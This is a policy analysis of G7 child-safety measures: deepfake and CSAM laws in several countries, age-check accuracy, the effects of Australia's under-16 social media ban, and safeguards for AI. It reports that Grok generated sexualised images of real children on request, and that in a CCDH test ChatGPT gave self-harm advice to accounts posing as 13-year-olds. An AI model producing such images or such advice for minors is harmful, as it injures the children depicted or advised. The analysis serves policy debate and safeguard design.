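Canada has proposed the shortest general deadline. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would give platforms 24 hours to remove two types of content, Calgary Journal's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026) reported. One is content that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor. The other is intimate content shared without consent, including sexual deepfakes, according to Voice Online's *New act will prevent children under the age of 16 from having*. Platforms would also have to label synthetic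 content. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, would oversee these rules, with fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater.

Under the bill, platforms need not search their services for harmful content, as the Western Standard pointed out, but later regulations could require them to use technology against images of child sexual victimisation. This would probably mean comparing uploads with a database of known images. That method works well against old photographs that offenders keep reposting, but it would miss an image that a chatbot has just made, because the image wouldn't be in the database.

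Canadian Heritage's *Statement by Minister Miller on protecting children in the digital age* (2026) still called Canada's act "proposed" on 30 November. The government had introduced the bill in June 2026. Officials expected it to take up to a year to pass and the new system another 18 months to set up, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to ban under-16s from social media*, so the 24-hour rule may not take effect until the end of 2028.

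### Pictures in swimwear and underwear

Most of the new laws would not cover Grok's many pictures of people in bikinis or underwear. The EU's rule on intimate images, which applies to people of any age, expressly excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that reveal no intimate parts. Its rule on child sexual abuse material uses the 2011 directive's definition, which requires sexually explicit conduct or a depiction of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. A chatbot that generates a picture of a 14-year-old in a bikini may therefore break neither rule.

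The Take It Down Act has much the same limit, because it covers only images that show nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. Older American law on child pornography is slightly broader, because some courts have applied it to pictures of clothed children that focus on the genital area in a sexual way. It would not cover an ordinary swimsuit picture.

British and Japanese law are broader on this point. In Britain the image must be "indecent", which a jury decides by ordinary standards, and the child need not be naked. Japan's definition includes pictures of a partly clothed child if they expose or emphasise sexual parts of the body and are sexually arousing. Japanese law may therefore do more than EU law to protect a real girl if a chatbot makes an image of her in a bikini, even though Japan does the least about images of invented children.

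There is good reason for caution, because a ban on every AI-made picture of a child in swimwear would catch a family that uses AI to remove a stranger from a beach photograph. EU lawmakers also wanted to spare "try-on" apps, which show shoppers themselves in clothes before they buy. But a law could focus on what the user did rather than how much skin is visible. France's 2024 offence of publishing a sexual deepfake without consent comes close to this. It requires a montage "of a sexual character", not nudity, so it could cover a deepfake of a real girl in a thong and a suggestive pose.

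Adults depend on these laws even more, since the rules on CSAM don't protect them. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish manipulated intimate images that are likely to cause serious harm. Italy already punishes harmful deepfakes of any kind, sexual or not, with one to five years in prison, under a law in force since October 2025. In Britain, it is an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it.

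### One photograph under three legal systems

Suppose that in mid-December 2026 a man finds a 14-year-old girl's selfie on a social network and asks the network's chatbot to undress her. The chatbot posts a realistic nude image, in which she is easy to recognise, beneath her photograph, and her classmates see it. The man and the girl live in the same country.

**France.** The man faces up to seven years in prison and a €100,000 fine for distributing a pornographic image of a minor online. If a court found the picture nude but not pornographic, prosecutors could still charge him with publishing a sexual deepfake, which carries up to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine. The company faces a separate case under the AI Act. It would have to show that it had reasonable safeguards, which would be difficult if one plain sentence was enough to get the image. The police can order the network to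 remove the post within 24 hours. The girl's family can also complain to the authorities about the chatbot or go to court themselves.

**The United States.** Federal prosecutors could charge the man with producing and distributing an altered image of an identifiable minor, which carries up to 15 years in prison. They would need to prove that the image shows "sexually explicit conduct", and simple nudity does not always qualify. The Take It Down Act covers nude fakes that don't meet that standard. Publishing one of a minor to humiliate her or for sexual gratification carries up to three years in prison. The man might argue that the chatbot published the image, not he, but that defense may fail if he knew that the chatbot replies in public.

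The network has 48 hours to remove the picture once the family asks. The company that built the chatbot has broken no federal law written specifically for such tools. The family could sue the company, but it could invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most claims over what other people post. Here the company's own system made the picture, and American courts have not settled whether the law protects chatbots.

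**Japan.** The lawyers would first dispute whether the picture depicts a real child, because the face is the girl's but the AI invented the body. The 2020 ruling helps the prosecution, although the graphics in that case were based on photographs of girls who really were naked. If the court rules that the picture is child pornography, the man faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to ¥5 million, or both. If not, he could still be charged with defamation or obscenity, which carry lower maximum penalties. The network has about a week to tell the girl whether it will take the picture down. No Japanese law specifically forbids the company from offering a chatbot that makes such pictures.

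The man could be prosecuted in all three countries if the police can find him. The consequences for the company vary far more. In France it could lose 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, in the United States it could lose a lawsuit after several years, and in Japan it might only have to answer a letter.

### Who must prevent the image from being made?

The G7 leaders called the ban on such images "non-negotiable" but did not say who must prevent them. At least four parties could have stopped the picture in the example: the man, the developer of the image model, the company that ran the chatbot, and the network that displayed the result. Deciding whom to blame is fairly easy when one company fills the last three roles, as with Grok and X.

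The EU's ban is harder to apply to a model that anyone can download. A company might publish a general image model, a second person might train it further on pornography, and a third might put the new version on a website with an "undress" button. The ban clearly covers the website. It probably also covers the second person, if they supplied a working system. The original developer has two possible defences. The ban applies to AI "systems", and under the AI Act a model is only a component of one. The developer could also argue that the further training was a "significant technical modification".

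There is a case for holding the developer responsible anyway. Only the developer can clean the data used to train the original model, whereas a website's owner can replace the site in an afternoon. But a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and most of them use it for harmless pictures. If developers had to answer for everything strangers later did with such models, few companies would publish them. A fairer rule would require the developer to take precautions before release, while it still has control, and would hold whoever removes them responsible for the result.

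EU lawmakers seem to have wanted something like this, since they wrote that a company's duty to correct misuse should take account of how it released the system, including "open-source releases". The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on the ban until 8 January 2027 and may still specify where a developer's duty ends. The other G7 members don't have to follow what it decides. Under the leaders' call, governments can keep prosecuting individual users and let companies choose their own safeguards.

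## Would the measures the G7 chose protect children?

Most of the measures the G7 chose would give children some protection, but usually not from having images made of them, as Grok did. Age checks, age limits and parental controls mainly affect what children see and do online. A safeguard in the image generator would have helped the children in Grok's images far more. The best evidence on age limits comes from Australia, which has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since December 2025. After three months, fewer children had accounts, but almost as many used the services as before, and their well-being had not changed.

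### How accurate are age checks?

Software that estimates age from a selfie is easier for users than an identity check, but it makes most of its mistakes with people close to the age limit, where accuracy matters most.

Before its ban began, Australia paid for an independent trial of more than 60 tools from 48 companies. The trial found age assurance practical and achievable, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. It also found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, according to *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* on the trade news site Biometric Update. A limit of 16 will therefore let through some children of 13 or 14 and block some 17-year-olds.

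*Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the tools in the trial wrongly refused about 8.5 percent of 16-year-olds and that, near the age limit, they were less accurate for female and non-white users. That rate is surprisingly low for people so close to the limit, because software that overestimates age as often as it underestimates it should refuse far more of them. Either the tools were very precise, or they tended to overestimate age, which would also let in more children under 16.

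The Free Speech Union of Australia re-analysed the trial's data and concluded that no commercial system was good enough for real use. It found that one recommended system would treat more than 40 percent of 10-year-olds as over 16. The group campaigns on free speech and calls its analysis preliminary, but even half that error rate would matter.

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), tests tools that estimate age from faces, using official photographs such as visa pictures and mugshots. In a test called "Challenge 25", a person must look at least 25 to pass, so a 17-year-old must look at least eight years older than they are. In May the best algorithm wrongly passed only 1.7 percent of people who were too young, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

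Telling children of different ages apart is harder. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported that in October 2024 the company Yoti's algorithm had NIST's best result for recognising 13- to 16-year-olds, but recognised only 57 percent of them. It also mistook 8.3 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds for 13- to 16-year-olds.

### How many 14-year-olds would get through?

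Suppose a social network uses selfies to enforce a minimum age of 16. Assume that the software guesses too high as often as too low, that its errors follow a bell curve, and that it misses a person's true age by 1.9 years on average. Yoti's average error in 2024 was 1.88 years. Out of every 1,000 people of each age, the results would be roughly these:

| The network admits anyone who looks at least | 14-year-olds admitted | 18-year-olds refused | 20-year-olds refused | 25-year-olds refused |
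|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 | 200 | 47 | 0 |
| 19 | 18 | 660 | 340 | 6 |

If the network admits everyone who looks 16 or older, one in five 14-year-olds gets in. If it requires users to look at least 19, it keeps out nearly all 14-year-olds but also refuses two-thirds of 18-year-olds and a third of 20-year-olds. Those adults would have to prove their age another way, probably with a document. Better software reduces both kinds of error, but with any given tool, the network can admit fewer underage users only by refusing more adults.

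The example leaves out children who cheat and selfies taken in bad light, so the real results would probably be worse.

### Privacy and anonymity

The most serious objection to age assurance is that a social network can't identify the children among its users without checking the adults too, and someone who criticises an employer or a government under a false name may reasonably refuse to upload a passport.

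The Australian trial gave critics an example of tools that require companies to keep more data than an age check needs. Some companies were building ways for regulators, police or coroners to retrace how a person had proved their age, according to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*. John Pane, a privacy specialist on the trial's advisory board, resigned in August 2025 over its preliminary report. Electronic Frontiers Australia, which he chairs, said in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released* that some of the trial's favourable claims contradicted its own evidence.

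Supporters of age checks usually reply that a separate company can check a user's age, tell the network only "yes" or "no", and delete the rest. That would remove most of the danger if the company did delete the data. A law therefore needs to limit what companies may keep, and the French ban failed partly because it set no such limits. e-Enfance supports age checks if they are robust, proportionate to the risk and respectful of privacy.

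### What Australia's ban changed

The Australian law requires ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that doesn't take them can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people who haven't logged in.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These totals don't measure how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have accounts on several platforms and some of the accounts may have been unused for years.

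Surveys of children give a better idea of the effect. The Australian regulator questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before or around the start of the ban and again about three months later. The main results in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) were:

| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
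| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use (users only) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About 13 in every 100 children went from having an account to having none. Ten of those 13 kept using the platforms without an account, and only three stopped. Another five in every 100 gained an account.

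Most of the children who still had accounts hadn't needed to trick an age check. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18 percent said an age check had got their age wrong. Whether platforms checked ages at all therefore mattered more than how accurate the software was.

The figure for continued use understates the ban's effect. Much of that use was watching YouTube, which the law allows without an account. In the previous four weeks, 74 percent of the children had watched it. A child who loses an account can no longer post or receive private messages on that platform.

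An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 from before the ban until three months after it took effect. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Two-thirds of those users had encountered an age check, but the most common kind only asked them to state their age.

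Barnes and colleagues also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that the ban covers only the younger one, so a sudden difference at 16 would probably be due to the law. They found no clear difference, but they had designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a gap of ten. The simple figures suggest a modest effect, since daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. A follow-up at 12 months is due in December 2026.

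Louise Holly, a researcher at the University of Geneva, called the findings worrying but did not think children were to blame. She argued in Sky News' *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* (2026) that the law was meant to change what platforms do. The Australian government has compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair, because a drinking age can be useful even if some teenagers still get alcohol, though it is much less useful if half the shops never ask for proof of age.

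One early result favours the ban. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed (17 percent, down from 23 percent), and fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out. Parents can more easily say no to a 12-year-old whose friends aren't on Instagram either. Publicity around the law may also have changed these attitudes.

### What children lost

An age limit also restricts what children can say and hear. Before the ban, one Australian child expected to lose touch with people overseas, and another wondered how to swap work shifts without Snapchat. After three months, 20 percent of the children in eSafety's survey reported a negative effect, 11.5 percent a positive one and 65 percent none. Some found it harder to communicate, while others felt safer or under less pressure to be online.

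Messaging services can replace some of what children lose. One parent said their daughter collected her friends' phone numbers before the ban and set up a WhatsApp group. A group like that keeps existing friends in touch, but it doesn't help a gay teenager in a small town find people like himself. The figures would probably be higher in both directions if platforms had enforced the ban properly.

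### Does social media damage teenagers' mental health?

The survey found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or general well-being. This does not show that social media is harmless, because so few children had stopped using it.

The wider evidence points to a small average effect. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. It compared the later mental health of those who spent more than two hours a day on social media with that of those who spent less than one. A year on, high depressive symptoms were more common among the heavier users, by about six in every 100 (margin of error three to ten). The difference was largest for girls of 12 and 13, at about 11 in 100. The results for anxiety and self-harm were unclear overall.

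This study is better than most because it allowed for each child's earlier symptoms, bullying, sleep and support from parents. It still couldn't rule out other causes, such as a divorce that makes a girl unhappy and also leads her to spend more time on her phone. Almost four-fifths of the participants were missing some data, which the researchers had to estimate.

An effect of this size would be too small to detect in the Australian evaluation. Suppose a ban moved 10 in every 100 children from more than two hours of social media a day to less than one, and that social media caused the whole difference in depressive symptoms between those two levels of use. About five of the 803 children in the regulator's sample would then avoid high depressive symptoms a year later. In a population of a million children, the same effect would spare about 6,300.

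Another Australian study, *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 365 children with an average age of almost 13 before the ban. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but age at first use explained only about 5 percent of the differences in anxiety and 3 percent in depression. The study surveyed the children only once, so the link may exist because anxious children went online sooner. Only a quarter of the social media users planned to stop when the ban began.

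*Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) reviewed the research and concluded that hours of screen time are too simple a measure of risk, which depends more on what teenagers see and how vulnerable they already are. If so, there is a good case for changing recommendation systems. The G7 ministers wanted this, but the leaders left it out of their call.

Some harms, such as grooming, justify action even though the evidence on depression is uncertain. A survey commissioned by the Australian government found that about 70 percent of 10- to 15-year-olds had seen harmful content and 14 percent had experienced grooming behaviour, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). But these harms are a more direct reason to act against strangers' messages and harmful videos than to ban every social network.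 The mental health evidence is also stronger for protecting 12-year-olds than for setting the limit at 15 or 16.

### Parental controls and protective defaults

Parental controls protect only the children whose parents use them, and in Arcom's French survey only half of parents blocked any apps or sites. Parents also often don't know enough to use the controls well. Three months into Australia's ban, a third of the parents whose children used social media didn't know their children were using it. Parents who believe their child isn't on TikTok won't set a time limit for it.

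Unawareness increased only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may have hidden what they were doing, or the parents may have assumed the law had dealt with it. Either way, children who run into trouble may find it harder to ask for help.

Some parents also disagree with official limits. Among the children who still had a restricted account, 11 percent said a parent had helped them past the age check. Some of those parents may have known their child and judged the risk well. But a system that relies on parents puts most of the work on families, including those with the least time to do it.

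Protective defaults, such as private accounts, work even if neither the child nor her parents open the settings. Neither Australian study tested such defaults, because the ban concerned only whether children had accounts.

Defaults for minors also depend on the platform knowing a user's age, and many Australian children had accounts that listed them as 16 or older. OpenAI's answer is to apply the protective settings whenever a user's age is unknown. Many people aged 18 to 20 would then have to show a document to prove their age, for the reasons in the worked example, but anyone wrongly treated as a minor would get a more cautious app rather than lose access.

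### Safeguards in chatbots

At least 20 million children in ten countries have used AI, according to UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026). Australian children did not use chatbots more often in the first three months after the social media ban, so the ban had not pushed them towards AI companions by then.

Cerioli and Hipp wrote *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development* for the iRAISE coalition. The coalition launched the study at a webinar on 21 May, according to Children and Screens' *Shaping GenAI's Impact on Child Development*, before presenting it in Paris in June. The study answered a G7 call for scientific contributions, and dozens of experts endorsed it, including Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, according to Children and Screens' *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development*.

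The study, whose subtitle refers to "anticipated benefits and risks", is better evidence of what experts expect than of which safeguards work. The figures that the Paris Peace Forum published with it are mostly about use. Half of American 15- to 17-year-olds had used a generative AI app by 2025, and nearly three in four American teenagers use generative AI for advice, emotional support or sensitive questions. Both figures can't be true of the same group, so the second probably covers only teenagers who already use AI, or comes from a different survey.

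Direct tests of chatbots are more useful for judging safeguards. In the CCDH test of ChatGPT that the French experts cited, users posing as 13-year-olds quickly received advice on self-harm. The 2025 test used three accounts and two hours of structured conversations, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). Newer models may do better, but the test suggests that recording a child's age achieves little unless the chatbot changes its responses.

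A safeguard that checks each answer separately can also miss harm that builds up slowly. A girl could talk to a chatbot about dieting for a month without getting a single alarming reply, even if her own messages show that she is developing an eating disorder. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares several lists of risks to young users. One of them, KORA, defines a child's dependency by the chatbot's outputs, while another, YAIR, looks at effects on the young person's mental health.

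UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) says that few countries have rules made for chatbots and calls for governments to prevent harm instead of reacting to it. Preventing harm from chatbots would mean testing them in long conversations as well as on single questions.

### Safeguards in image generators

The EU's new rules include cleaning the training data as a safeguard. This is worth doing for its own sake, since nobody should build a product from recordings of abuse. But a model may still produce similar material from what it learned from other data, so the company also has to train it to refuse certain requests and has to scan each picture before the user sees it.

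Scanning would not catch everything. If a scanner had stopped 99 percent of the roughly 23,000 sexualised images of children in CCDH's estimate, about 230 would still have appeared. If it had also wrongly blocked 1 percent of Grok's other 4.6 million images, users would have lost about 46,000 pictures. That loss seems acceptable, because a user can ask for another picture, but a girl can't make her classmates forget a sexualised image of her.

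Like a selfie check, a scanner can't reliably tell a girl of 16 from a woman of 19, so a ban on undressing that covers only children will fail to protect many teenagers. A ban on undressing any real person avoids this problem and also protects adults.

X's restrictions in January, which included a rule of this kind, are some of the best public evidence on safeguards. They had gaps, but X reduced the harm within days by changing its product, without checking anyone's age.

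Outsiders can rarely measure such safeguards properly, because testing whether a model will produce child abuse images can be a crime. Hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation can report the images they find, but they don't know how many requests a model refused.

### Which measures would have helped the children in Grok's images?

| Measure | Effect on the Grok images | Harm it addresses better |
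|---|---|---|
| Age checks on users | Small, since adults could still use the tool | Children's access to pornography |
| Minimum age for accounts | Some, because fewer children would post photographs | Heavy use at 12 or 13 |
| Parental controls | Small | Late nights and unsuitable apps |
| Private accounts by default | Moderate for children who posted their own pictures | Messages from strangers |
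| Refusing to undress real people | Large | The same abuse of adults |
| Fast removal | Limits the spread after the harm has begun | Old abuse images that offenders repost |

Private accounts might have helped more than their prominence in the G7 texts suggests. Most of the children Bouchaud identified had posted their own pictures on X. If their accounts had been private, strangers could not have seen those posts or asked Grok to alter them. The setting would not have helped the child actors, whose photographs are already public, or children whose school or parents had posted the picture.

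An age limit would have protected some of the same teenagers by keeping them off X, but it would have restricted the girls while leaving the tool available to the men who misused it. It would also have protected no one above the limit, though the G7's definition of a child includes 16-year-olds.
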